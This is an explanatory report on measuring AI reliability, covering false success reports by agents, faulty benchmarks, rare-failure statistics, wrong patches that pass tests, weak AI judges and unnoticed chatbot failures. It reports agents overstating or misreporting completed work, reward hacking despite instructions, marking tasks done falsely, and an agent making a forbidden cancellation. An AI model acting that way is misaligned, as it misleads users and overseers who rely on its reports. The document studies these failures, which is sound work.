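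This evidence comes largely from Greenblatt's own experience, along with what others told him, and it doesn't give an error rate for typical users. He often leaves agents to work alone for long periods on tasks near the limit of their ability, and he expects far fewer such failures when a person works closely with an agent on ordinary software. His comparison of the two models is also uncertain, because his tasks changed around when he switched. Some people told him that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, oversells its work less.

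Greenblatt gave about a 70% chance that the behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year and about a 45% chance that it would almost disappear. These estimates were for tasks as demanding for future agents as his tasks were for these agents. But he thought the behaviour was very likely to persist on work where even experts disagree about quality.

### Hiding a gap or failing to notice it

Greenblatt calls the pattern "apparent-success-seeking" and mainly blames training in which graders scored hard-to-check work inaccurately. He suspects it is a collection of learned habits, and doesn't think the agents are deliberately sabotaging their work. He concedes that in many of his examples he can't tell how much of the problem is due to a lack of ability.

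Readers disagreed about the explanation. One thought Greenblatt was too generous, because agents doing their best to produce whatever training had rewarded would do everything he described. Another distinguished agents that put too little effort into the real task relative to appearing to succeed from agents that try hard and make innocent mistakes. This reader suggested that innocent mistakes could be the more serious safety problem, because they are harder to notice. A third pointed to AI Village, a public experiment with groups of agents, in which agents had simply marked hacking challenges as completed.

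The cause of these failures affects how to fix them. If they only reflect limited ability, more capable models should fail less often on the same tasks. But if training has rewarded the appearance of success, a more capable model may instead write more convincing reports of incomplete work.

Asking the agent whether it finished is a useful first check. Greenblatt found that when asked "did you complete the full instructions?", the agent typically admitted immediately that it hadn't. It could therefore recognise the gap when asked, but the question may have prompted it to compare its work with the instructions for the first time, so the admission doesn't show that it knew about the gap when it wrote its report.

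A better test would keep the unfinished work the same and change only what the agent is told about how it will be checked. If agents disclosed more gaps when they expected someone to inspect the work itself than when they expected someone to read only the report, a lack of ability couldn't explain the difference. If disclosure stayed the same, and a fresh copy of the model given the same record also missed the gaps, a lack of ability would be the better explanation. Greenblatt's examples don't include this comparison.

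### Claims of success compared with the actual result

In 2026, one developer directly measured false reports in a small test of agents that operate a web browser. Two models, Mistral Small and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, attempted four tasks 20 times each. After each run, a program checked the page against a condition that was fixed in advance and never shown to the agent.

| Task | Mistral Small, false reports of success | gpt-oss-120b, false reports of success |
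|---|---|---|
| Log in | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Add elements up to a target number | 18 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Operate controls that change | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Delete elements until one remains | 12 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

The agents falsely reported success in 91 of the 160 runs (57%) and never reported a failure. In five other runs, Mistral Small hit the step limit before reaching a conclusion. Someone relying on the agents' reports could not have told successful runs from failed ones.

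But these agents could report a failure when it was obvious. In a separate set of runs, the developer ended the session halfway through the login task, which brought the login page back. Mistral Small correctly reported the problem in 18 of 20 runs. This fits the view that many false reports occur because the agent doesn't notice an error.

An older model, Llama 3.3 70B, provides an even clearer example. In 34 of 89 runs, it logged in, correctly took the "Logout" link as evidence of success, and then clicked the link, which logged it out. It then cited the "Login" link that had reappeared as proof that it was logged in. When the developer put three other links ahead of "Logout", this failure occurred in none of 26 runs, because the agent no longer clicked "Logout". A model concealing a failure would have had no reason to cite evidence against itself.

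The test used simple tasks and fairly small models, and nobody else has repeated it. The 57% depends on the choice of tasks, since the same two models made no false reports when the task was to log in. The results also can't establish what caused the failures Greenblatt saw, which involved stronger models and much longer tasks.

Some evidence on stronger models comes from system cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's tests and risks. Greenblatt cites the one for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic called its best-aligned model "on essentially every dimension we can measure". When given impossible tasks and clearly told not to reward hack (get a good score by unintended means), the model still did so about 20% of the time, a rate similar to that of earlier models. This figure doesn't measure false reporting, because a model can use a forbidden shortcut and then admit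 it.

Greenblatt doubts that such tests fully capture the problem. Agents misbehave most on tasks near the limit of their ability, and that limit rises as they improve. A developer that repeats the same test may therefore see progress while users, who have moved on to harder tasks, see little change.

### Epoch AI's tests on its own staff's work

Some unfinished work is easy to notice. In the Remote Labor Index, a 2025 test of agents on freelance projects, Scale AI found that 35.7% of failed submissions included incomplete or malformed files. Some of these files were truncated videos or empty folders, which a client would notice on opening them. The best agent completed 2.5% of the projects to an acceptable standard.

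More recent failures can take an expert to spot. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested models on its employees' work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. In the October 2026 round, six models attempted 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch graded the work against a list of requirements that it would apply to an employee. The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Epoch would have rejected any of this work or sent it back for revision if an employee had submitted it.

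One of GPT-6 Astra's errors would be particularly easy to miss. In a pilot experiment on other models, it set their token budget (the amount of text they could produce) too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A reader who saw only the write-up would not know that a mistake in the set-up had caused them. Hong and colleagues' description does not show whether GPT-6 Astra had recognised the mistake.

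In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six more models. None met Epoch's employee standard on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although they scored nearly the same on Epoch's index of general capability. In research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas and keep their first attempts, and they had trouble identifying the most important findings.

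Fable 5.2's average of 82% does not mean that it finished 82% of the tasks or left only 18% of the work. The requirements it missed may have been the hardest ones, and a person still has to find them. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet? Not yet, but it will claim otherwise* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a much larger gap on one complete research project. Agents had to discover a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published. Their best attempts achieved at most 15% of that technique's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time.

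Hong also found that models preferred their own output to better human work. The models may have judged the work by different criteria than people do, so this doesn't prove that a polished appearance misled them. But it is a reason for caution when using one copy of a model to check another's work, as Greenblatt did. The reviewer may approve weaknesses that the first copy left in, and if a developer uses such a reviewer as a grader, training will reward those weaknesses.

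## Benchmarks on which models score close to 100 per cent

Most of the failures above came from obscure questions or long jobs, but models also occasionally fail on very easy questions. Standard benchmarks are poorly suited to showing how often this happens. Developers usually stop using a benchmark once scores level off at around 90% to 95%, because they assume that faulty questions explain the remaining errors. For example, the best score on Vals AI's *MATH 500* (2026), an archived leaderboard for a set of mathematics problems, was 96.4%. That figure doesn't show whether the model or the answer key was wrong on the other 3.6%.

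### Rebuilding old benchmarks

Vendrow and colleagues tested this assumption in early 2025 on questions from 15 older benchmarks. They gave each question to several leading models, then read every question that at least one model appeared to get wrong. They corrected wrong official answers and removed questions that were contradictory, ambiguous or missing information. They called the revised sets "platinum benchmarks", on which a fully reliable model should score 100%.

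The researchers removed 310 of the 3,062 text questions and corrected the answers to another 26, so 11% had been faulty. They also removed 352 of 600 questions about images. One arithmetic problem describes 14 bags of cookies and asks how many bags there are, but the answer key said 2. Another mentions ten cattle stalls at first and twenty later. These counts are minimums, because the researchers did not read questions on which every model agreed with the answer key.

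| Benchmark | Questions checked | Removed | Corrected | Share of models' apparent errors due to faulty questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school word problems) | 300 | 26 | 1 | 48% |
| SVAMP (simpler word problems) | 300 | 27 | 3 | 77% |
| SQuAD2.0 (reading comprehension) | 250 | 86 | 4 | 82% |
| MMLU (high-school mathematics) | 270 | 2 | 0 | 5% |
| Winograd (what a pronoun refers to) | 200 | 5 | 0 | 10% |

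The usual assumption held for about half of the errors on GSM8K. The other half were real mistakes by the models, and no model answered every question correctly across the cleaned sets. The best model, OpenAI's o1 at its high reasoning setting, had an average error rate of 0.75% on the text questions.

Some of the failures are surprising. One question describes somebody who stirred coffee with a pen, which was a bad idea "because it got full of ink", and asks what "it" was. Most of the models chose the pen rather than the coffee. When asked which of two events happened second, three models named the first one more than 85% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly worked out that a school trip needed exactly 737 buses, then rounded up to 738 because "we can't have a fraction of a bus". It made this mistake, which a reader skimming the working could easily miss, on 20% of similar problems whose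 answer was a prime number.

Newer benchmarks have faulty questions too. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) describes an update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems in a very difficult mathematics test. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) found that benchmark errors accounted for 63% of the error cases that its experts audited from six benchmarks. According to *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026), errors in GSM8K reappear in later benchmarks that reuse its questions.

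### Newer models on easy questions

The models that Vendrow and colleagues tested are now almost two years old, and some common errors from that period have nearly disappeared. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) repeated a 2024 test of office tasks and found that the best models no longer updated the wrong calendar event. They almost never sent information to the wrong email address, although GPT-5.5 once sent an email to a placeholder address.

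*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 new questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four similar versions, and each model answered every question six times. The paper used these answers to estimate how often a model would get all four versions right four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row. The last column below shows what that figure would be if every attempt were independent and had the same chance of success.

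| Model | One attempt right | All 16 right | All 16, if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 23% |

All four models did much better than they would have if their failures were independent, because each model's failures clustered on the same questions. GPT-6.2 Astra got nearly every question either right every time or wrong every time. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model never got right, and half from questions it got right only sometimes.

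An AI judge classified about 40% of the failed cases as off by one or wrong in a single element. Most wrong answers came without a warning. OpenAI's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 7% of their failed cases, Google's in 14% and Anthropic's in 39%.

GPT-6.2 Astra's error rate of 2.2% doesn't estimate how often it fails on everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images. People working without tools also made mistakes, answering the original question from each group correctly in 90.8% of attempts.

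### How many clean trials a low failure rate needs

Even with perfect questions, a benchmark may be too small to reveal rare failures. If a model fails each trial independently with probability p, the chance that it completes n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so for large n the bound is about

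3/n.

A model that answers 500 questions without a mistake could still have a failure rate of 0.6%. A perfect score on the 274 cleaned GSM8K questions is consistent with a failure rate of up to 1.1%, or about one error in every 91 questions. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 trials with no failures.

A model also has to be considerably better than the target to have a good chance of passing. With a true failure rate of 1 in 100,000, it would get through 300,000 trials without a failure only 5% of the time, compared with 74% of the time at a rate of 1 in a million. A single failure raises the number of trials needed to about 474,000.

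### Small failure rates over many steps

An agent may take hundreds or thousands of steps on one job, so it can need a lower failure rate per step than a single question would require. If each step succeeds independently with probability s, all k steps succeed with probability sᵏ. At 99.9% per step, all 1,000 steps of a job succeed only 37% of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). For a 99% chance that all 1,000 succeed, the agent needs a failure rate of about 1 in 100,000 per step.

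| Success rate per step | Clean trials needed to show it | All 10 steps succeed | All 100 succeed | All 1,000 succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 300 | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 3,000 | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 30,000 | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |
| 99.999% | 300,000 | 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% |

Real agents can do better than this. Their failures may cluster, as in *Humanity's First Exam*, so that some jobs go wrong several times and others not at all. They can also notice and repair mistakes. An agent that repairs 90% of its failed steps effectively raises its success rate per step from 99.9% to 99.99%, and its chance of finishing 1,000 steps correctly from 37% to 90%.

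But an error has to be noticed before it can be repaired. *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026) studied a guessing game in which the questioner can't tell when a failure has already lost the game. The models then play the remaining rounds with no chance of winning, even if they make no further mistakes.

### Testing the inputs most likely to fail

Hundreds of thousands of trials are expensive, and most of them only confirm that the model can answer questions it nearly always gets right. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to use fewer trials. They turned GSM8K questions into nine templates with blanks for names and numbers, generated about 100,000 versions of each, and tested three fairly small models on them.

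The failures were concentrated on particular numbers that would have been hard to guess in advance. In a problem about juggling balls, 82% of the failures of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b came when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. In another template, 81% of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's failures involved the number 35, and the model repeatedly got 35 × 43 wrong.

The researchers found them automatically with the cross-entropy method, an established technique for studying rare events. It starts by drawing all versions of a question equally often. After each round, it raises the chance of drawing names and numbers that were common among the failures. After ten rounds, the researchers mixed some uniform sampling back in so that every version could still be drawn.

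This sampling deliberately produces more failures than uniform sampling would, so a simple count would greatly overstate the failure rate. Kim and colleagues correct for this by weighting each failure by P/Q, where P is the input's chance of selection under uniform sampling and Q is its chance under the new sampling. The estimated failure rate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of inputs tested.

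In an invented example, 5% of the versions contain the fraction 2/7 and fail 2% of the time, while the rest fail 0.02% of the time. The true failure rate is 0.05 × 2% + 0.95 × 0.02% = 0.119%. A tester draws 10,000 versions, half of them with 2/7, and sees 100 failures among the versions with 2/7 and one among the others. The raw failure rate is 1.01%. To correct for the oversampling, the tester weights each failure by its group's true share divided by its share of the sample, which is 0.05/0.5 = 0.1 for versions with 2/7 and 0.95/0.5 = 1.9 for the others. The corrected estimate is (100 × 0.1 + 1 × 1.9)/10,000, or 0.119%. Uniform sampling would have found only about 12 failures in 10,000 versions, so its estimate would have been much less precise.

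The method needed up to 156 times fewer model runs than uniform sampling for equally precise estimates, but that figure comes from one template and one model. Almost all the other savings were between 1 and 17 times. The saving also depends on how the model answers. In these tests, a model attempted each input several times and gave its most common answer, which removes many random errors and leaves the repeated ones. In the record case, the saving was 156 times with 16 attempts per input but only 1.06 times with four. (These ratios count inputs, so the 16 attempts on one input count as a single run under both methods.)

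Kim and colleagues distinguished between models that all scored above 99.9%. On one template, Qwen2.5-Math-7B failed 0.0614% of the time and gpt-oss-20b 0.0254%, a 2.4-fold difference that an ordinary benchmark would miss. Many of the failure rates they measured were still well above 1 in 100,000, the "five nines" of the paper's title. They left out combinations of model and template with too few failures to measure, where a method that takes less compute would be most useful.

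The correction can also be badly wrong if the sampling misses a type of failure. In the invented example, the single failure without 2/7 counts as much as 19 of the others. The estimate would have been 0.100% without that failure and 0.138% with two like it. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) found much larger errors on programming tasks that can fail in several ways. Where the sampling covered the fewest of the known failures, weighted estimates were far below the directly counted rate, or far above it when one rare failure happened to appear.

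### Choosing which prompts to repeat

A tester may want to know which prompts can fail as well as how often failures occur overall. Broadwater and Broadwater studied this in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026), using 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a safety benchmark where a failure is an unsafe response. They ran each prompt five times and then, separately, 150 times.

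Running each prompt 150 times instead of five hardly changed Qwen 2.5 7B's overall failure rate, which went from 7.50% to 7.54%, while the number of prompts that failed at least once doubled, from 771 to 1,554. Five runs were enough to estimate the average failure rate, but far too few to show that the model handles a particular prompt reliably. A prompt that fails 2% of the time has about a 90% chance of passing all five runs, but about a 95% chance of failing at least once in 150.

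The researchers then trained a program to predict which apparently safe prompts would fail later, using each prompt's wording and meaning and the results of the five runs on other prompts. Of the Qwen prompts with no failures in five runs, 16.0% failed at least once in the 150. Among the tenth that the program ranked as riskiest, 40.8% did, which is 2.54 times the rate for the whole group. Testing only that tenth would still have missed about three-quarters of Qwen's hidden failures. For a second model, Gemma 3n E4B, the riskiest tenth failed at 1.87 times the rate for the whole group.

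Much of this gain doesn't need a trained program. Ranking prompts by their similarity to ones that had already failed gave a 2.40-fold improvement for Qwen. The number of hidden failures is less certain, because the automatic judge agreed with a human on only 80% of 200 responses. One mistaken verdict in 150 runs is enough to make a safe prompt look like a hidden failure.

### From test questions to real use

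All of these statistics describe the inputs the tester sampled. Kim and colleagues' corrected estimate is the failure rate when every version of a template is equally likely, but real users don't choose fractions at random. If only 1% of real questions in the invented example contained 2/7, the failure rate in use would be about 0.04%, a third of the benchmark figure. A tester who knew how often users ask each version could replace P with those frequencies and reuse the same results. This is one reason to study real conversations as well as benchmarks.

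Models may also have seen the test questions during training. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* compared scores on GSM8K with scores on newly written questions of similar difficulty. Some models were up to 8% less accurate on the new questions, probably in part because they had memorised some of the GSM8K questions. Many of the leading models showed little sign of memorisation.

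Real requests are often messier than test questions. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) found that adding random, irrelevant documents to a model's input could sharply reduce the accuracy of strong reasoning models. A model that is nearly perfect on short, clean questions may do noticeably worse when a user pastes in a long email thread. The template method can't easily measure this, because it needs thousands of variations whose right answers a program can calculate, and questions about real email threads rarely have answers that can be calculated this way.

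## Agent work that passes automatic tests and is still wrong

Software is easier to check automatically than an answer about an email thread, because a program can run the software and compare the result with the intended one. Developers use such tests to decide whether an agent's code works and, in training, which attempts to reward. The tests only cover behaviour that somebody thought to test, so wrong code can pass.

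### What a test checks

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark for coding agents, contains 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. The agent gets the project's code and a description of a problem, and writes a set of changes, called a patch. The benchmark then runs tests that failed before the project's developers fixed the problem and passed afterwards. Where possible, it also runs tests that passed before and after the fix, to check that the patch hasn't broken anything else. A patch that passes all these tests counts as a success.

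*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) gives an example from SymPy, an algebra library. Points in SymPy must have real coordinates, so SymPy checks each new point and raises an error if a coordinate has an imaginary part. But when users switched off automatic evaluation, the check treated every number as having an imaginary part, so SymPy rejected even the point (1, 2).

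The project's developers corrected the check. A coding agent called CodeStory simply skipped it whenever evaluation was off.

| Point created with evaluation off | Original code | Agent's patch | Developers' fix | Did the benchmark's tests try it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | Error (wrong) | Accepted (right) | Accepted (right) | Yes |
| (i, 1), where i is the square root of −1 | Error (right) | Accepted (wrong) | Error (right) | No |

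The agent's patch passed the tests because it solved the reported problem. But it also disabled a safeguard, and a user would discover this only after creating an invalid point.

### Re-examining patches that passed

Three coding agents produced 877 patches that passed SWE-bench Verified, and Wang and colleagues studied all of them. The benchmark runs only the test files that the developers changed for their own fix, so the researchers first ran each project's full set of tests and found that 68 patches (7.8%) were wrong. They then had a language model write new tests to compare each patch with the developers' fix, and found differences in 260 patches (29.6%).

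A difference is not necessarily an error, because an issue often doesn't specify every behaviour. The researchers inspected 77 of the 260 patches and judged 22 certainly wrong, four correct and 51 unclear. Half of the 22 solved the issue but broke something else, as in the SymPy example. Another six solved it for only some inputs. The researchers estimate that about 11% of all passing patches were wrong, counting none of the unclear ones as wrong.

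A later project, SWE-ABS, used the official fixes to write stronger tests. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) count 2,682 patches that fail these tests, out of 14,446 passing patches from 39 agents (18.6%). *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that one top score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

Some of those rejections are mistaken, because a test based on the official fix may require details that the issue never mentions. Shen and colleagues rechecked 60 of the rejected patches and judged eight to be correct. Most of the eight had failed over details such as the name of a helper function. The stronger tests also miss errors, since three of 30 patches that had passed them were wrong.

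Newer benchmarks have similar problems. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but OpenAI withdrew this advice after an audit. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks are broken. Some have tests so strict that they reject working code, which makes scores too low. Others have tests that cover too little of the requested feature, so incomplete work passes. Human reviewers named weak coverage as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, while OpenAI's AI-assisted review did so in 4.1%.

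Weak tests can also affect training. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) identified 484 wrong patches that had passed the tests in a set of training tasks.

### Whether maintainers would accept the code

An open-source project's maintainers decide which proposed changes, or pull requests, to merge into its code, and they care whether other people can read and maintain that code. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked four active maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects to review 296 AI-written pull requests and 47 human-written ones that the projects had already merged. METR didn't tell them which were which. The AI-written pull requests came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 2025.

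The maintainers rejected about 32% of the human-written changes. METR treats this as a measure of how much maintainers' decisions vary, and divides each model's acceptance rate by the human rate of 68%. A model with 34% of its work accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%. Before the adjustment, maintainers would have rejected between half and two-thirds of the AI patches that passed the tests. After it, the share is still roughly half.

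The maintainers rejected patches mainly because they didn't solve the issue, broke other code, or were of poor quality, for example verbose or inconsistent with the project's conventions. The mix of reasons varied by model, and GPT-5 did notably worse on quality than Anthropic's models. Because some rejections concerned only quality, the study does not show that half of the passing patches were functionally wrong.

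The comparison with human code is also uneven. The agents had one attempt and no chance to respond to feedback, which human developers usually get, but METR favoured the agents by asking the maintainers to overlook missing tests. The exact size of the gap is uncertain with so few maintainers, but it appeared in all three projects. The gap also affects estimates of how long a task an agent can handle. Judged by the automatic tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded half the time on tasks that take a person about 50 minutes, but METR puts that figure at about 8 minutes when the maintainers' decisions are used instead.

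Somewhat newer models also struggle to meet maintainers' standards. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from Cognition, a company that makes a coding agent. Maintainers wrote the benchmark's criteria for merging. When it launched in June, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 34.3% on the 100 hardest tasks. In one task, the model had to send all warnings through a new function, but it sent only the first line of some longer warnings through it. Users would see the same text, so a test of the output would pass. The fault would matter only if somebody later changed the function.

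Agent code that has been merged can also be wrong. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 merged pull requests written by agents. The odds that one later needed a fix were 1.62 times those for human-written changes in the same projects. At the time of merging, the ones that would need a fix looked nearly the same as the rest. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 merged agent changes that were supposed to make software faster. Eighteen did, but nine brought no significant gain or made it slower. In 17 of 28 cases, the tests that came with the change also passed on the old code, so they couldn't have shown the difference.

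### Three ways to score a customer-service agent

Companies that use agents for customer service usually have no answer key for each conversation, so many have a language model read the transcript and judge whether the agent succeeded. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) tested this practice on tau2-bench, a benchmark in which agents help simulated customers of an airline and a shop while following a written policy. Two 2025 models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, produced 2,160 conversations.

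The benchmark's built-in scoring compares the final database and the agent's actions with an answer key. The language-model judge, GPT-4.1 mini, is given the transcript but not the answer key. Im's third evaluator is a simple rule that compares whether the task required a change to the database with whether the agent made one.

In one episode, a customer asked the agent to cancel a reservation, which the policy didn't allow. The agent cancelled it anyway, and the conversation ended politely. The judge passed the episode, but the built-in scoring failed it because the final database was wrong, and the commitment check failed it because the task called for no change.

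Im and a colleague labelled 120 episodes without seeing any evaluator's verdict. They recorded whether the agent had handled the task correctly, followed the policy, and been right to change the database or leave it alone. Im weighted the results to represent all 2,160 episodes. By these labels, the agents got the task wrong in about 43% of episodes. The catch rates below are calculated from that figure and the errors Im reports.

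| Evaluator | Wrong but passed, share of all episodes | Right but failed, share of all episodes | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in scoring | 7.0% | 11.2% | 84% |
| Commitment check | 21.6% | 1.9% | 50% |
| Judge | 39.9% | 1.8% | 8% |
| Judge with the policy document | 37.8% | 0.0% | 13% |

When the judge was wrong, it had almost always passed an episode that should have failed. These errors weren't random, since it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when it judged an episode twice. With or without the policy document, it passed all 11 episodes in which the agent had made a forbidden change, according to the human labels. The other two evaluators caught all 11.

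The commitment check cannot determine whether a change was correct. People judged the agent's decision about changing the database to be wrong in 53 episodes, and the check missed 29 of them. In 25 of those 29, the agent needed to make a change and did, but the change's content or timing was wrong. The built-in scoring missed 13 of the 53. It also checks only the outcome, so an agent that broke the policy could still pass.

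A stronger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, did better but still passed six of the 11 forbidden changes. When given the policy document, it caught all 11 but also rejected 40 of the 55 episodes that people had found entirely correct. The commitment check matched or beat most of these judges at no model cost, but it had the advantage of using the part of the answer key that shows whether a change was due. A company would have to specify this for each type of request.

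None of the four evaluators in the table beat a rule that calls every episode compliant with the policy. That rule matches the human labels on policy in 68.8% of episodes, the share that were compliant, while the evaluators matched them in 59.5% to 67.2%. The judge passed nearly every episode, so its verdicts were almost the same as the rule's. The built-in scoring and the commitment check measure something other than compliance. For example, the built-in scoring fails an agent that follows the policy but books the wrong flight, and that verdict counts as a mistake when compared with the labels on policy.

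The human labels used as the standard were also unreliable. Even after the two people discussed the criteria and labelled policy compliance again, they agreed on only 74% of episodes, not much more than chance would produce when most episodes are compliant. The differences between the evaluators and the simple rule were small for a sample of 120.

Im also had another model approve database changes before they happened, but this didn't significantly reduce forbidden changes. In one episode, the approving model rejected a valid order change five times because it couldn't confirm the order's status. It had received only the first 800 characters of the order record, and the status came at character 950.

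### What a pass rate says about reliability

If a share s of outputs passes and a share w of those passes is wrong, the share of outputs that both pass and are right is

s(1 − w).

If a coding agent passes the tests on 80% of tasks and 11% of its passes are wrong, as Wang and colleagues estimate, it produces passing code that is also correct on 71% of tasks. That share falls to 65% if 18.6% of passes are wrong, as the SWE-ABS tests suggest. If the tests never reject correct code, the agent's error rate is therefore 29% or 35%, not 20%. Somebody who receives only the passing patches faces an error rate of 11% or 18.6%, and a higher pass rate doesn't necessarily lower it.

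The gap is much larger for Im's judge, which passed about 95% of episodes when only about 57% were correct. About 42% of its passes were wrong. The built-in scoring passed 53% of episodes, and about 13% of those passes were wrong. Its pass rate was still close to the true figure because it also failed some correct episodes.

### How often code reviewers catch these errors

Since tests let some errors through, many teams add a reviewer. Shen and colleagues measured how well AI reviewers do this job, using 90 patches for the web framework Django that had passed the benchmark's tests. The researchers rechecked the patches and found that 55 were wrong and 35 were correct. Three Claude models reviewed every patch at three effort settings, which control how much work a model does before answering. The models could read the project's code and run their own tests.

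| Reviewer | Catch rate, low effort | Catch rate, high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 33% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 35% | 51% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 22% | 49% |

Across all settings, the reviewers rejected correct patches in 27 of 315 reviews, or about 9%. The SWE-ABS tests reject 16.7% of passing Django patches. If all of those are wrong, Opus 5.5 at high effort would let through wrong patches amounting to 7.5% of those it reviewed, less than half as many as with no reviewer.

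These catch rates may be too low. Shen and colleagues counted 55 patches as wrong, but 32 of them failed a test that may demand more than the issue asked for, so a reviewer could reasonably have accepted them. Without those 32, the study no longer shows that high effort catches more errors than low effort.

Agents can also write more tests to catch wrong patches, but these tests can reject correct ones too. In *SWEPatchTest* (2026), the set-up that caught the most wrong patches (88.6%) accepted only 50.2% of correct ones. Agents' own test runs also miss errors. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) found that when agents using a Qwen model ran the relevant test files and the tests passed, 28% of their patches still failed the benchmark's hidden tests.

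There is less evidence on human reviewers. METR's study can't provide a catch rate because it had no separate standard for checking the maintainers' verdicts. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), OpenAI researchers inserted bugs into code and compared the company's paid contractors with two AI critics. Both critics caught many more of the bugs than the contractors did, although the contractors spent a median of 50 minutes on each task. The researchers attributed this mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, and then to gaps in their knowledge of the subject. They noted that the best human reviewers might do better.

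Giving human reviewers an AI review to read may not help them find the most serious errors. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a controlled study in which expert developers with AI-written reviews found additional minor problems but no additional serious ones. The reviews didn't save them any time.

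## Failures in 196,704 ChatGPT conversations

Most chatbot conversations have no automatic tests or second reviewer. If an answer misses the point, only the user is there to notice, and the developer may never hear about it. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, March 2026) estimates how often ChatGPT users gave no sign that something had gone wrong.

The analysis started with 196,704 English-language conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chats. WildChat's creators gave anonymous users free access to ChatGPT and in return published the conversations without identifying details. The chats took place in 2023 and 2024 with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the failure rates are for models that are now several generations old.

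### Labels and counts

The language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated each conversation, recorded signals such as contradictions or false confidence, and sorted failures into eight patterns. A conversation counted as a failure if ChatGPT missed the user's goal. The failure was visible if the user complained or corrected ChatGPT, and invisible otherwise.

| | Conversations | Share of those analysed |
|---|---|---|
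| Kept for analysis | 168,563 | 100% |
| Missed the user's goal | 29,640 | 17.6% |
| Missed it, and the user objected | 6,582 | 3.9% |
| Missed it, and the user gave no sign | 23,058 | 13.7% |

Of the failures, 78% were invisible. If users missed every failure they stayed silent about, they would have caught 22% of failures, and about 14% of all conversations would contain an undetected failure.

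Users may check an answer without openly challenging it, as in one of the published examples. A user asked which US city had the most gun murders in 2019, and ChatGPT confidently answered Baltimore, with 348 homicides. The user then asked about Chicago, and ChatGPT gave a figure of 492. When the user asked again which city had the most, ChatGPT switched to Chicago without acknowledging the change. The labelling model classed this as a confident error that the user accepted without challenge, but the question about Chicago looks like a check, and the user left with the better answer.

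When other models did the labeling, Claude Opus 4.6 found much the same mix of patterns, but GPT-5.2 put far more failures in a category for those with no clear explanation. A revised version of the study reports agreement between annotators using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa for invisible failures was only 0.46 when annotators worked from the transcript alone. It rose to 0.70 when they also had the signals that models had recorded, but sharing them can raise agreement even when the signals are wrong.

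Potts and Sudhof also work at Bigspin AI, a company that works on this problem, so they have a commercial interest in the result. They have published their data and code, so others can check it.

### Common patterns

The most common patterns were drifting from the request and giving wrong answers confidently. When the model drifts, it moves on to related topics, adds material nobody asked for, or loses track of a requirement. When it gives a confident wrong answer, it states an error or an invented detail without hedging, and the user accepts it or builds on it.

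In another pattern, the model competently answers a slightly different question from the one the user asked, and neither the user nor the model mentions it. In some conversations, the model keeps producing the same output despite corrections. Other conversations end with the request unresolved.

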